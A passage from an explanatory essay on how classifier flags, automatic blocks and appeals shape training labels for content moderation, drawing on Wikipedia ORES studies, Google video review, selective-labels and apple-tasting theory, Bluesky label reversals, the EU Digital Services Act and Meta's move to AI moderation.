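TeBlunthuis and colleagues judged whether reverts were deserved by how often a third editor undid them. If flags mainly led patrollers to revert good edits, the share of reverts undone should rise. For unregistered editors, it fell slightly, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33 to 2.92 percent at the highest, with no clear change at the lowest. For registered editors without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, it did not detectably change at any threshold.

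This favours attention over persuasion as the explanation, but only weakly, because third editors may have seen the same flags and a wrong revert that nobody notices stays in place. For unregistered editors, other editors undid a smaller share of reverts just above the "likely damaging" threshold than just below it, so by this measure patrollers were more often right when they reverted a flagged edit. But patrollers also reverted more edits above the threshold, and the fitted rates imply about 14 undone reverts per 1,000 edits just above it, compared with about 10 just below.

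TeBlunthuis and colleagues mainly studied fairness. Patrollers look for signs of trouble such as a missing account, so newcomers and unregistered editors get extra scrutiny while damage by other editors escapes notice. Flags can make moderation fairer by drawing attention to that overlooked damage. At the "likely damaging" level, the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors was 18 percentage points just below the threshold and under 6 just above it.

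The researchers also studied the other sign of a newcomer, a missing user page. Here, at the lowest level, flags widened the gap in treatment instead of narrowing it. A flag raised the revert rate from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for registered editors without a user page, but only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for those with one. The researchers suggest that patrollers may not have been singling out editors without user pages to begin with. Flags seem to have made treatment more equal for people without accounts, but the evidence does not show this for newcomers in general.

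The fairness result complicates the case against using flags as a source of labels, because reviewers without a classifier also examine edits unevenly. Labels based on their reverts would understate damage by registered editors. Flags partly correct this for edits above the threshold, but the old pattern remains below it, and may be worse than before if patrollers have moved their time to flagged edits. The comparison at the threshold cannot show whether they did. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also compared reverts before and after ORES was introduced, but revert rates varied too much over time to measure a change.

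They question whether thresholds are a fair way to direct attention, and point to Huggle, a patrolling tool that lists edits by how likely they are to be vandalism, so that patrollers can start with the most likely and work down. A sorted list has no sudden jump between nearly identical edits, but patrollers who run out of time still leave the lowest-scoring edits unexamined, and these still become weak negatives for any classifier trained on reverts.

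### A smaller effect in 17 language editions

A later study of the same tool found much smaller effects. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied a regression discontinuity to about four million edits from 17 Wikipedia language communities in 2019 and 2020. A flag at the highest level raised the revert rate by about 3 percentage points. A flag at the lowest level raised the log-odds of a revert by 0.02, compared with 1.23 in the earlier study.

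The difference is hard to explain because the two studies cover many of the same communities and much of the same period. One possible reason is how they placed the thresholds, which changed over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to find the threshold in force when each edit was made, whereas Wang and Zhu describe thresholds that vary by filter and language edition. If a threshold changed and the analysis did not account for it, some edits would be assigned to the wrong side, which would make the jump look smaller. This is a guess, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

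Wang and Zhu also found that the flags' effects varied with community size. In small communities, the lowest flag raised the revert rate by about 2.4 percentage points, a large increase given that patrollers there reverted only about 2 percent of edits near that threshold. The same flag had almost no effect in medium and large communities. In large communities, the highest flag had the most effect, raising the rate by about 3.6 points. Wang and Zhu infer that patrollers in large communities concentrate on removing the worst edits, while those in small communities look at anything doubtful. The labels therefore depend on which threshold reviewers act on, which may not be the one engineers intended.

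Flags also had mixed effects on fairness. At the lowest level, they narrowed the difference between unregistered and registered editors in small communities, widened it in medium ones and had no detectable effect in large ones.

The effect of lower-level flags depended on how many people were already watching an article. The lowest flag added about half a percentage point to the revert rate on articles with few active editors, and had no detectable effect on busier articles. Editors who already follow an article will see a bad edit with or without a flag. An AI assistant's answer usually goes to only one user, so flags may matter more for labels of AI behaviour than for Wikipedia edits. This is an inference from how the two settings differ, and neither study measured it.

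### Which ORES models learned from reverts

Flags' effect on reverts reaches a later classifier only if engineers train it on reverts, as they did for some ORES models but not others. According to Wikimedia's documentation page, *ORES*, languages with "basic" support had a "reverted" model, which predicted whether editors would eventually revert an edit. Engineers built it from the edit history, assuming that editors usually revert damaging edits and leave others alone. Wikimedia acknowledges that editors also revert many edits for other reasons. Under this assumption, every damaging edit that patrollers overlooked also counts as good, and this error matters more for the feedback loop.

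Languages with "advanced" support had two other models, "damaging" and "goodfaith", for which Wikimedia asked volunteers to label edits. Halfaker and Geiger describe the labelling tool, Wiki Labels, which gives volunteers a sample of edits to judge and hides who made each one. The labels therefore do not depend on which edits patrollers noticed.

RCFilters flags edits using the "damaging" and "goodfaith" models. Its flags changed which edits patrollers reverted, but those reverts were not used as training labels for either model. The large jumps at the thresholds are good evidence that flags influence where patrollers direct their attention, and they show how much a feedback loop could distort labels. They are not evidence that ORES's own flags distorted the training of these two models.

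TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that engineers trained the "damaging" models on both hand-labelled edits and edits by established editors. The engineers assumed that the established editors' edits were harmless. If some were damaging, the models learned to overlook similar damage. Any such error comes from that assumption and would exist even if RCFilters had never flagged anything.

Wikimedia replaced its revert-based models where it could. An October 2017 entry in Wikimedia's *Status Update (May 2, 2018)* (2018) reports cleaning up old "reverted" models where better support was available, and the Community Data Science Collective notes that a language loses "basic" support once it has "advanced" support. In languages that still had only the "reverted" model, a feedback loop could form if patrollers used its scores to choose which edits to check and engineers later retrained it on the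 resulting reverts. Many tools worked only with advanced support, which probably limited how often this happened.

Later work returned to predicting reverts, including *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), which presents a classifier that predicts whether editors will revert a revision. Reverts are convenient labels because editors produce them in their ordinary work, whereas some ORES models needed tens of thousands of hand-labelled examples. But if the training history includes edits from a period when patrollers used RCFilters, the older classifier's flags helped determine which edits the newer one learned to treat as damaging. The older classifier can thus pass its blind spots to the newer one, even if its own labels were carefully collected and engineers never give the newer one its scores.

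### Hints inside a video

Flags can also direct reviewers to one part of an item. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system with a deliberate feedback loop. Reviewers mark the segments of a video that break any of hundreds of detailed policies. They have limited time for each video, so they often have to choose which parts to watch. A model scores short segments for each kind of violation, and the reviewing tool displays the results as hints.

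The first version plotted the scores as a line graph along the video's timeline so that reviewers could jump to the peaks. The second marks suspect segments in advance and lets reviewers accept or reject them. The designers set the threshold to catch as many violations as possible while ensuring that at least 40 percent of the marked segments are actual violations. Engineers then retrain the model on the segments that reviewers confirm, correct or add.

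Before the second version, negative examples came from videos in which reviewers had marked no violations. Deodhar and colleagues call these negatives weak because a violation could have been in a segment nobody watched. They added the reject button partly to collect clean negatives, since a reviewer who rejects a hint has judged that specific segment.

In a test of the hints, two ordinary reviewers and one expert judged each video independently, and the expert's verdict counted as correct. On a sample of live videos, the first version of the hints raised the ordinary reviewers' precision by 9.8 percent and their recall by 1.4 percent, compared with review without hints. The second version raised precision by a further 10.0 percent and recall by a further 5.6 percent. Reviewers also submitted 24 percent more segments per video with the second version than with the first.

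The model also improved. In the three months after the first hints appeared, the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose by 4.9 percent for nudity, 5.9 percent for sexually suggestive content and 8.6 percent for illegal acts. The number of positive labels grew by 12 to 13 percent in each area. Deodhar and colleagues evaluated the model on labels that reviewers had produced without model-generated segments, so the gain isn't simply the result of the model reproducing its own suggestions. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the same number of extra labels collected without hints would have improved the model as much, or more.

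The paper reports little sign that hints caused reviewers to miss violations elsewhere or accept suggestions without checking. With the second version, 56 percent of the segments that reviewers submitted did not overlap with any hint, and reviewers accepted 35 percent of the hints, close to the 40 percent that the designers expected to be correct.

Reviewers still look outside the hints, since 56 percent of submitted segments come from there, but this figure doesn't measure how many violations they miss. Hints could reduce the number of violations reviewers find outside them even with a share that high. Measuring this effect would require comparing how many violations reviewers find in the unhinted parts of the same videos when the hints are shown and when they are hidden.

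The acceptance rate also does not show whether reviewers accept the right hints. If 40 percent of hints are correct and reviewers accept 35 percent at random, they would accept 14 correct hints and 21 wrong ones out of every 100, and reject 26 correct ones. The overall acceptance rate would be the same. The improvement in precision and recall makes such careless reviewing unlikely, but those figures measure verdicts on whole videos. The hint model learns from segment labels, and a reviewer can reach the right verdict from one obvious violation while leaving wrong labels on other segments.

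The expert reviewers are a better check because they have no fixed productivity targets and can watch more of each video. Deodhar and colleagues say the experts look beyond the hints. But if an expert and an ordinary reviewer both miss a violation and clear the video, the test counts their agreement as a correct decision.

The reject button supplies clean negatives only for segments the model flagged. These can train the model to raise fewer false alarms, but they cannot reveal violations that it scores low. The model doesn't flag a brief violation of an unfamiliar kind, and a reviewer short of time may never watch that part of the video. If nobody marks anything else in the video, its segments, including the one with the violation, can enter the training data as weak negatives.

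## Automatic decisions that never receive a human label

A user may report a violation that reviewers overlooked, but nobody reads an answer that the system blocks on its score alone. In the medical example, the system blocks 2,000 answers a week, and the engineers have no way of knowing that 200 of them are acceptable. They store all 2,000 as violations, though they could instead leave them out of the training data.

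### Storing the blocks or leaving them out

Storing the automatic blocks as violation labels makes 200 of the 5,000 recorded violations wrong, an error rate of 4 percent. Errors at that rate would do the next classifier little harm if they were scattered, but a classifier's errors tend to cluster.

Suppose all 200 wrongly blocked answers quote a package leaflet. The assistant gives 250 answers that quote a leaflet in the week, and the system blocks all of them although only 50 break the policy, so 80 percent of the stored labels for these answers are wrong. The automatic blocks have a precision of 100 percent when measured against the stored labels, but their true precision is 90 percent.

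Leaving out the blocked answers avoids the false labels but also removes 1,800 real violations, more than a third of the 4,800 that the system blocked or flagged, and probably the most blatant ones. The next classifier then has no examples above the blocking threshold and must extrapolate from the review band. Suppose reviewers find violations in 20 percent of the answers at the bottom of the band and 55 percent of those at the top. A simple model would continue the upward trend past the threshold, which would be right for most of the blocked answers but wrong for the leaflet ones. A more flexible model might assign almost any score there, and could score a blatant violation low because nothing in its training set resembles it.

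Still, the error is more likely to be corrected if the blocks are left out. If the new classifier happens to score leaflet answers a little lower, they fall into the review band, reviewers clear four in five of them, and the engineers get the labels they were missing. If the blocks are stored, hundreds of leaflet answers are marked as violations, and the score will probably stay where it is. But the correction depends on luck, and a similar chance drop in score could let blatant violations reach users.

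Statistical reweighting can't make up for the missing labels either. A standard correction for uneven sampling gives each labelled example a weight of $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that an item like it gets a label, so that the kinds of answer reviewers rarely see count for more. For leaflet answers $\pi$ is zero, so there are no labelled examples to weight.

One could also fill in missing labels selectively. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding data where human decision-makers are consistent, so that a model can learn what they seem to know, provided that their consistency comes from expertise. Automatic blocks don't meet that condition, because a classifier treats similar texts alike by applying the same formula to all of them, whether or not the formula is right.

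Some spam filters look for outside confirmation instead. Stalwart's *Learning*, a documentation page for a mail server, explains that the server's filter does not collect training examples based on its own output alone, because that could reinforce wrong classifications. According to Stalwart's *Automatic learning*, the filter by default stores a message it has classified as spam if at least two tags from blocklists of internet addresses support the verdict. Legitimate messages are harder to collect because they rarely carry proof that they are legitimate. One source is messages that the filter classified as spam but a rule for trusted senders delivered anyway. The server stores these as examples of good mail, which corrects the wrong verdicts without human labels. The developer of an AI assistant has fewer such signals. A second classifier could provide one, unless it was trained on the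 same stored examples.

### Accuracy on the reviewed answers

The classifier's good performance on reviewed answers does not show that its blocks are right, although engineers may trust them for that reason. Another developer could have the same 8,000 reviewed answers and the same verdicts, but a system that blocked 1,000 violations and 1,000 acceptable answers. Any statistic calculated from the reviewed answers would be identical for both developers, even though 90 percent of the blocks would be right at the first company and 50 percent at the second.

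The reviewers' verdicts do set limits on the combined precision of blocked and flagged answers. It would be 30 percent if none of the 2,000 blocks were right and 50 percent if all were. Narrowing that range takes either verdicts on blocked answers or an assumption about them, usually that precision keeps rising with the score. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails for the kinds of answer that the classifier wrongly gives high scores.

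The same gap makes it hard to compare an old classifier with its replacement. When the replacement would release an answer that the old one blocked, the store has no human verdict to show which was right. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core of the problem: the evaluation data come from the decision system that one is trying to improve.

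### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the general problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court learns whether the defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them. If an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can tell whether the recommendation was right. The outcomes of released defendants are a poor substitute for the missing ones because those defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. Labels are selective whenever earlier decisions determine which cases have one. Doctors, for example, get test results only for the patients they choose to test.

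The work's full title also includes the term "unobservables", meaning information that the decision-maker had but the data lack. For example, a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that was never recorded in the file. Two defendants with identical files, one released and one jailed, may then differ in a way that matters, which would make the released defendant's record a misleading guide to what the jailed defendant would have done.

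Automatic blocks are easier to study in this respect because the engineers have the text from which the classifier computed its score, and no hidden impression influenced the decision. But they lack the comparison cases available in bail research. Judges differ in how readily they release people, and courts often assign cases to them more or less at random, so a researcher can find released defendants who resemble those jailed by stricter judges. A single threshold treats all leaflet answers alike and leaves no reviewed ones for comparison. Raising the threshold would help a little, but it would add only the answers that had scored just above the old threshold to those that reviewers see.

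### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which the learning program makes the decisions itself. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced it in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, and *Apple tasting* (2000) treats it more fully. Apples arrive one at a time, some of them rotten. The program must taste or discard each apple, and it makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten one or discards a good one. It finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. This is one-sided feedback, in which only one of the two possible decisions reveals the true label.

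Email works this way. As *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (2006) describes it, a filter puts messages it considers good in the recipient's mailbox and quarantines or discards the rest. The recipient may notice spam in the mailbox and report it, but will not come across a good message in quarantine in the normal course of reading. For the medical assistant, sending an answer to a reviewer corresponds to tasting it, and blocking it corresponds to throwing it away. (The 90,000 released answers don't fit the model, because they go unread by reviewers too.)

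A program that never checks its rejections can keep a false rule for ever:

1. By chance, the first three leaflet answers that reviewers see are all violations. If one leaflet answer in five breaks the policy, this has a probability of 0.8 percent, but in a policy area with 500 similar kinds of answer it would happen to about four of them.
2. The program concludes that leaflet answers are violations.
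3. It blocks the next leaflet answer, so no reviewer reads it and no label arrives.
4. Without a new label, the program has no reason to change the rule, and it meets the following leaflet answer in the same state as before.

At 200 wrong blocks a week, the rule produces 10,400 a year, and the last is no more likely to expose it than the first. If the program instead wrongly classified leaflet answers as acceptable and sent them for review, the reviewers would find the violations and the rule would change. Over time, the errors that remain therefore tend to be wrong rejections, and the classifier blocks too much.

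Occasional checks are enough to prevent this. Let $T$ be the number of items, and take a program that, with feedback on every item, would wrongly accept at most $M_+$ of them and wrongly reject at most $M_-$. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved that one can convert it into a program that gets feedback only on accepted items and makes, on average, at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

mistakes, as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result. The result assumes that some rule under consideration fits every label.

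With a small probability $\eta$, the learner accepts an item it would otherwise reject, to check its label. Over $T$ decisions, these checks add at most $\eta T$ mistakes on average, from accepting items that should have been rejected. With full feedback, the learner would correct itself after each wrong rejection and make $M_-$ of them in total. With only occasional checks, it makes about $1/\eta$ wrong rejections before each correction, or about $M_-/\eta$ in total. The sum $\eta T + M_-/\eta$ is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, and each term then equals $\sqrt{T M_-}$.

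With 100,000 items and $M_- = 10$, the program should check 1 percent of its rejections. The formula allows 2,000 mistakes on top of $M_+$, far more than the 200 wrong blocks in the example, because it covers a worst case in which the program would reject nearly everything. For the medical assistant, checking 1 percent of blocks means reading about 20 answers a week, with an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of the 200 wrong blocks in the first week. Over a million items, the formula allows about 6,300 mistakes, so the allowed error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.6 percent, while the error rate of an unchecked false rule stays constant.

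The number of mistakes a program makes under one-sided feedback depends heavily on what it has to learn. Raman and colleagues compare two simple cases. If every kind of apple is good except one, the program can accept everything until it tastes the bad kind, and it makes a single mistake. If every kind is bad except one, the program has to keep tasting apples it would otherwise reject, and its mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$ whatever method it uses. A policy that permits most things and forbids a few is therefore much easier to learn from one-sided feedback than one that forbids a whole area with a few exceptions. The rule on dosing advice, at least among answers that mention a dose, may be closer to the harder case.

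Checks can be chosen without randomness. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, showed that a deterministic program can learn whatever is learnable with full feedback. Their program gives a candidate rule more weight each time the rule favours accepting an item that the program rejects, and it accepts an item when the rules in favour have enough combined weight. But randomness becomes valuable when no rule fits all the labels, as will happen if reviewers make mistakes. If the best rule disagrees with about $\sqrt{T}$ of the labels for $T$ items, a randomised program's mistakes grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ in the harder cases, and a deterministic program's as $T^{3/4}$. For a million items, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 mistakes compared with about 32,000.

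### Learning from spam that nobody checks

*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) tested spam filtering for users who never look in the spam folder. This one-sided feedback can severely impair the Perceptron, a classic learning method that adjusts its weights only after a mistake. This is probably because users correct it when spam reaches the inbox, which moves it towards rejecting more mail, but they never see good mail in the spam folder, so no correction moves it back.

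Converting a standard method by the apple tasting recipe solves this, but Sculley found that the converted method may collect more labels than it needs. Unmodified margin-based learners did significantly better. They also update after a correct decision if the item was close to the boundary, so a good message that only just reached the inbox shifts the boundary in favour of similar messages. The boundary can therefore move in both directions without the filter deliberately accepting messages it classifies as spam. Requesting labels selectively was also successful. The practical motive, Sculley writes in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, is that trustworthy labels for messages can be costly to get.

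The review band in the medical example serves much the same purpose as the margin. Reviewers' verdicts on answers just below the blocking threshold can correct how the classifier treats similar answers just above it. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who can't check many blocks, and it may explain why spam filters work as well as they do. But the verdicts don't help with errors far from the threshold. If the classifier scores every leaflet answer at 0.99, reviewers never see one, and the answers they do see may be too different to correct the error.

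### A refused loan and a blocked text

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) gives bank lending as an example of one-sided feedback. When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment or default to record. To get the missing label, the bank must lend to someone it expects to default. Pagan and colleagues point out that hiring has the same structure, because an employer learns about the skills of only the candidates it hires.

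A reviewer can still read a blocked text and decide whether it broke the policy, without any user having to receive it. The apple tasting model is too pessimistic here because it counts every check on a bad item as a mistake, whereas the developer pays only for the reviewer's time. Active learning, in which a program can request the label of any item at a fixed cost, is a closer match. Moderators could have labels for all of their cases, but these would be less firm than the labels the lender has for some of its cases.

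Labels are therefore missing in moderation mostly because the review budget is limited. Reading all 2,000 blocked answers would add a quarter to the reviewers' weekly load of 8,000. Reading the 90,000 released answers as well would bring the total to more than twelve times the current load.

Reading the blocked answers may not produce better labels, however. The reviewers in the example are right 90 percent of the time when they judge unaided, so they would wrongly clear 180 of the 1,800 violations and mark 20 of the 200 acceptable answers as violations. That makes 200 wrong labels, the same number as storing every block as a violation. If a classifier is right in 99 percent of its blocks, ordinary reviewers would add errors.

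But the two sets of 200 errors have different effects. If reviewers slip at random, they mark 65 of the 250 leaflet answers as violations, or 26 percent, which is close to the true 20 percent. Storing the blocks as labels marks all 250 as violations. The next classifier can learn from the reviewers' labels that most leaflet answers are acceptable, but not from the stored blocks. A developer might reasonably store the blocks as labels for kinds of answer that people have recently read and found to be nearly all violations, and treat other blocked answers as unlabelled. Reviewers would also have to judge each answer without knowing that the system had blocked it. If they knew, then at the deference rate of 0.3 used earlier, they would mark 74 of the 200 acceptable answers as violations instead of 20.

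### When there is nothing to read

Some automatic decisions leave a reviewer without the text needed to judge them. If the system stops the assistant in the middle of an answer, the rest of the answer doesn't exist. If it blocks the user's question, there is no answer, and the reviewer can judge only what the assistant might have written. Even a complete answer can be hard to classify if the block ended the conversation, because sometimes only the user's next message would show whether advice on a dose was meant for a particular person. A developer may also delete blocked material to protect privacy, which makes the gap in the labels permanent.

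The contrast with lending is weakest for AI systems that take actions as well as write text. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's computers tries to delete a folder, and a classifier blocks the command. A reviewer can tell from the command whether it broke a rule such as "never delete files without permission". But if the policy forbids harmful deletions, the correct label depends on whether anyone needed the files, and blocking the deletion prevents the complaints or program failures that would have shown this. The developer is then in the same position as the bank. Running the command on a copy of the system would recover part of the answer, but it would not show whether a colleague would have needed the folder a month later. The theory of apple tasting applies in full to such cases, including its assumption that checking a decision means letting the action go ahead. Sculley's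 results are a weaker guide because they come from email, where a wrong acceptance usually wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

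## Appeals and reversals as corrections to automatic decisions

An institution that doesn't otherwise review its automatic blocks may still learn about some of them through appeals, in which the people affected ask it to reconsider a decision. If a reviewer concludes that the item complied with the policy, the institution reverses the decision and restores the item. When a system removes an item based on its score alone, the verdict on appeal is often the only human label the item gets.

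In the medical example, the system wrongly blocks 200 answers a week. If users appeal 5 percent of these blocks and 80 percent of the appeals succeed, the developer corrects eight labels and 192 remain wrong. Those 192 include the two failed appeals, which are now harder to correct because a person has confirmed the wrong verdict.

### Who appeals

People appeal only if they notice the decision, know they can contest it and care enough to do so. Someone whose post is removed from a social network has lost something they made, while someone whose question to an AI assistant goes unanswered can rephrase it or look elsewhere. Even 5 percent may therefore be too high for the medical example, though this is a guess, since the available figures on appeals come from content moderation.

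People who appeal are not typical of everyone affected. Suppose nurses requested 100 of the wrongly blocked answers and parents requested the other 100. If nurses appeal 9 percent of their blocks and parents 1 percent, there are still ten appeals, but about seven of the eight reversals concern nurses' questions. A classifier trained on these corrections might learn to release answers phrased for nurses and continue to block the same information when a parent asks for it. Engineers cannot remove this bias by weighting the appeals, because they do not know how likely each user was to appeal. In a random audit, they would know each block's chance of being reviewed because they would set it.

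Appeals don't correct wrongful releases, such as the 900 violations among the released answers, because a user who receives forbidden dosing advice got what they asked for and has no reason to appeal. Social networks are somewhat more likely to catch such errors because other people can see a post and report it, but a human moderator may never read the report. Meta declined to say how many reports its human moderators never review, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). More recently, Meta has used language models to take items out of the review queue when it is sure they break no rule, as EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports. If the model is wrong about an item, the person who posted it has no reason to complain.

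Appeals therefore change labels almost entirely in one direction, from "violation" to "acceptable". This is useful where one-sided feedback has made a classifier block too much. But a developer who relied on appeals alone would make the classifier more lenient wherever users complain and never make it stricter.

### What the success rate of appeals can show

Institutions can easily count how many appeals succeed, but this number is a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong. Let $w$ be the share of blocks that are wrong, $a_1$ the share of wrong blocks that users appeal, $a_0$ the share of correct blocks that they appeal, and $s$ the share of appeals against wrong blocks that succeed. If every appeal against a correct block fails, the success rate of all appeals is

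$$\frac{w a_1 s}{w a_1 + (1-w)a_0}.$$

In the medical example, $w$ is 10 percent. If users appeal 1 percent of the 1,800 correct blocks, there are 28 appeals in all and eight succeed, a success rate of 29 percent. If they appeal 5 percent of the correct blocks, the same share as for wrong blocks, there are 100 appeals and the success rate falls to 8 percent, even though the classifier is the same. A developer could also divide the eight reversals by all 2,000 blocks and report that only 0.4 percent were reversed, which would make the share of wrong blocks look 25 times smaller than it is.

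YouTube's figures from 2020 show how far these measures can diverge. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company relied more on automatic removal and accepted that it would take down more videos by mistake. According to its transparency report, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos from January to March. Uploaders appealed about 166,000 of those removals, and YouTube reinstated about 41,000 videos, or 25 percent of those appealed. From April to June, it removed about 11.4 million videos, uploaders appealed about 325,000 removals, and it reinstated about 161,000 videos, or 49 percent.

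The share of removals that uploaders appealed rose only from 2.7 to 2.9 percent, so anyone watching that share alone would have seen little sign of trouble. The doubled success rate was a warning, but we can't tell from it how many of the other 11 million removals were wrong. These figures also combine automatic and human removals, and they are now six years old.

Appeals are still an efficient way to find errors. A reviewer who reads 28 appeals in the medical example finds eight wrong blocks, whereas 28 blocks chosen at random would contain about three. Users can also provide information the classifier did not have, such as that a question came from a pharmacy student preparing for an exam. But if the reviewer reversed the block because of that explanation, the new label may be a poor training example for a classifier that receives only the text of the answer, because two nearly identical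 answers now have opposite labels and nothing in the text explains the difference.

### Reversed decisions on Bluesky

Most platforms publish at best totals of their moderation decisions, but the social network Bluesky publishes a log of individual ones. Its moderation service attaches content labels such as "porn" or "rude" to posts. These labels are public and can hide a post or put a warning on it, so they are decisions, not training labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected all the content labels the service applied in 2025, including about 15.7 million on posts.

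The researchers used the time between a post and its label to judge which labels were automatic, reasoning that no person could label millions of posts within seconds. The company's own transparency report largely supports this. It confirms that staff apply the labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" by hand, and says they also apply 18 percent of "nudity" labels and 8 percent of "self-harm" labels by hand.

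The service can also cancel a label it has applied. Singh and colleagues analysed 206,724 cancelled post labels and measured the time from each post's creation to its label's cancellation.

| Content label | Median time from post to label | Median time from post to cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 21 hours |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 1.5 days |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 3.4 days |
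| Rude | 8.4 days | 12–15 days |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 12–15 days |
| Spam | 1.7 seconds | 44–47 days |
| General warning | 8.1 seconds | 44–47 days |

The service cancelled only some labels, so the two columns describe different sets of posts, and subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of how long a wrong label lasted. When the service applies a label within seconds, nearly all of the delay must come after the label. A developer that retrained every week could correct a typical "sexual" label before the next round or the one after, but a typical "spam" label would stay wrong through about six rounds. For "rude" and "intolerant", much of the delay probably comes before staff apply the label.

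Most of the cancelled labels were of kinds applied automatically. Singh and colleagues suggest that authors may have reported the mistakes, but the log does not record why the service cancelled a label. The long delays for "spam" and general warnings could also have occurred because the service found a faulty rule weeks later and undid its effects in bulk.

The researchers do not give a reversal rate. Dividing the cancellations by all post labels from 2025 gives about 1.3 percent, though some of the cancelled labels may predate 2025. It is more useful to compare the cancellations with the number of wrong labels. The researchers judged 555 posts with automatic content labels, about 111 from each of five categories, and considered 90.3 percent of them unsafe. If the share they judged harmless in each category holds for all labelled posts in that category, about 360,000 of roughly 10 million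 automatic labels were on harmless posts.

If that estimate is right, the service cancelled enough labels to cover at most 57 percent of these errors, and probably fewer, because some cancellations only replaced one label with another. According to Bluesky's 2024 moderation report, the service applied the label "sexual-figurative" mainly after artists appealed against automatic labels on their drawings. The estimate is rough, because nine tenths of it rests on 16 posts labelled "sexual" that the researchers judged safe. But even half of 57 percent would be far above the 4 percent in the medical example. People who post on Bluesky can see the labels on their own posts and may lose readers because of them, so they have a stronger reason to act than most users of an AI assistant do.

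The researchers also read 1,000 randomly chosen posts and judged 27 unsafe, of which the service had labelled only six. Of the 21 it missed, 17 belonged to categories that staff apply by hand, usually after someone reports the post. Reversals could not have corrected any of the 21 because there was no decision to reverse.

### What European law requires

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to let users complain about moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how platforms decide these complaints, and platforms may not decide them solely by automated means (Article 20(6)). People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so they can challenge some wrongful releases.

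This rule guarantees some human involvement, but not an independent human label. A platform can still remove the post automatically, and no person has to look at it unless someone complains. The wording also does not rule out having a language model recommend a verdict for a staff member to confirm. That would produce an assisted label, and the reviewer might defer to the model's recommendation as well as to the original decision. Article 20 also does not require the platform to use the outcome when it retrains its classifier.

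The DSA also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. For each moderation decision, they must send a public database a statement of reasons that includes whether they used automation. Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found gaps in the database, including limited reporting by platforms and too little information about the content concerned. Anyone studying labels also cannot use the statements to learn the results of later complaints, because platforms write each statement when they make the decision. The totals in platforms' reports do not show which automatic decisions were reversed or which kinds of post they concerned.

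The duty to handle complaints applies to services that make users' material public, so it would probably not cover an AI assistant's private answers. A developer that wants human verdicts on blocked answers would have to offer appeals voluntarily.

### Meta's move away from human reviewers

Appeals matter more for training when human reviewers make fewer of the initial decisions. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wanted to replace more than 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*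 places it in 2026. Ekonomichna Pravda also reports that human moderators usually handle users' appeals.

In the medical example, if the language model replaced 90 percent of human review, people would judge 800 flagged answers a week instead of 8,000, and the model would label the other 7,200. The 28 appeals would then make up about 3.4 percent of human verdicts instead of 0.3 percent, and more if users also appealed the model's decisions. A larger share of human labels would therefore come from the users most likely to complain.

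Meta says its tests justify the change. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement claiming that the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing Meta's rules, and find 10 percent more actual violations. A year earlier, Meta had claimed only that language models were beginning to exceed human performance in "select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the 2026 figures come from internal tests without independent verification, and that the published accounts do not explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered.

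Depending on how Meta defined a "mistake", its system could wrongly remove either fewer or more posts than unaided reviewers do. In the review band of the medical example, unaided reviewers find 2,700 of the 3,000 violations and wrongly mark 500 acceptable answers as violations. A system that found 10 percent more violations would find 2,970 and miss 30. If a "mistake" is a wrongful removal, 13 percent fewer mistakes means 435 wrongful removals, so the system finds more violations and wrongly removes fewer answers. If a "mistake" is any wrong verdict, the reviewers make 800, including the 300 violations they miss, and the system makes 696. Only 30 of these are missed violations, so the other 666 are wrongful removals, a third more than the reviewers make. Nothing published shows which definition Meta used, and its reviewers' real error rates could give a different result.

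The test results also depend on whose decisions were used as the correct answers. These may have come from the most experienced reviewers, whom Meta says it uses to check new systems, but the comparison would be fair only if those reviewers worked without seeing the system's verdict. If the tests instead used past review decisions, they would favour a model trained on the same kind of decisions.

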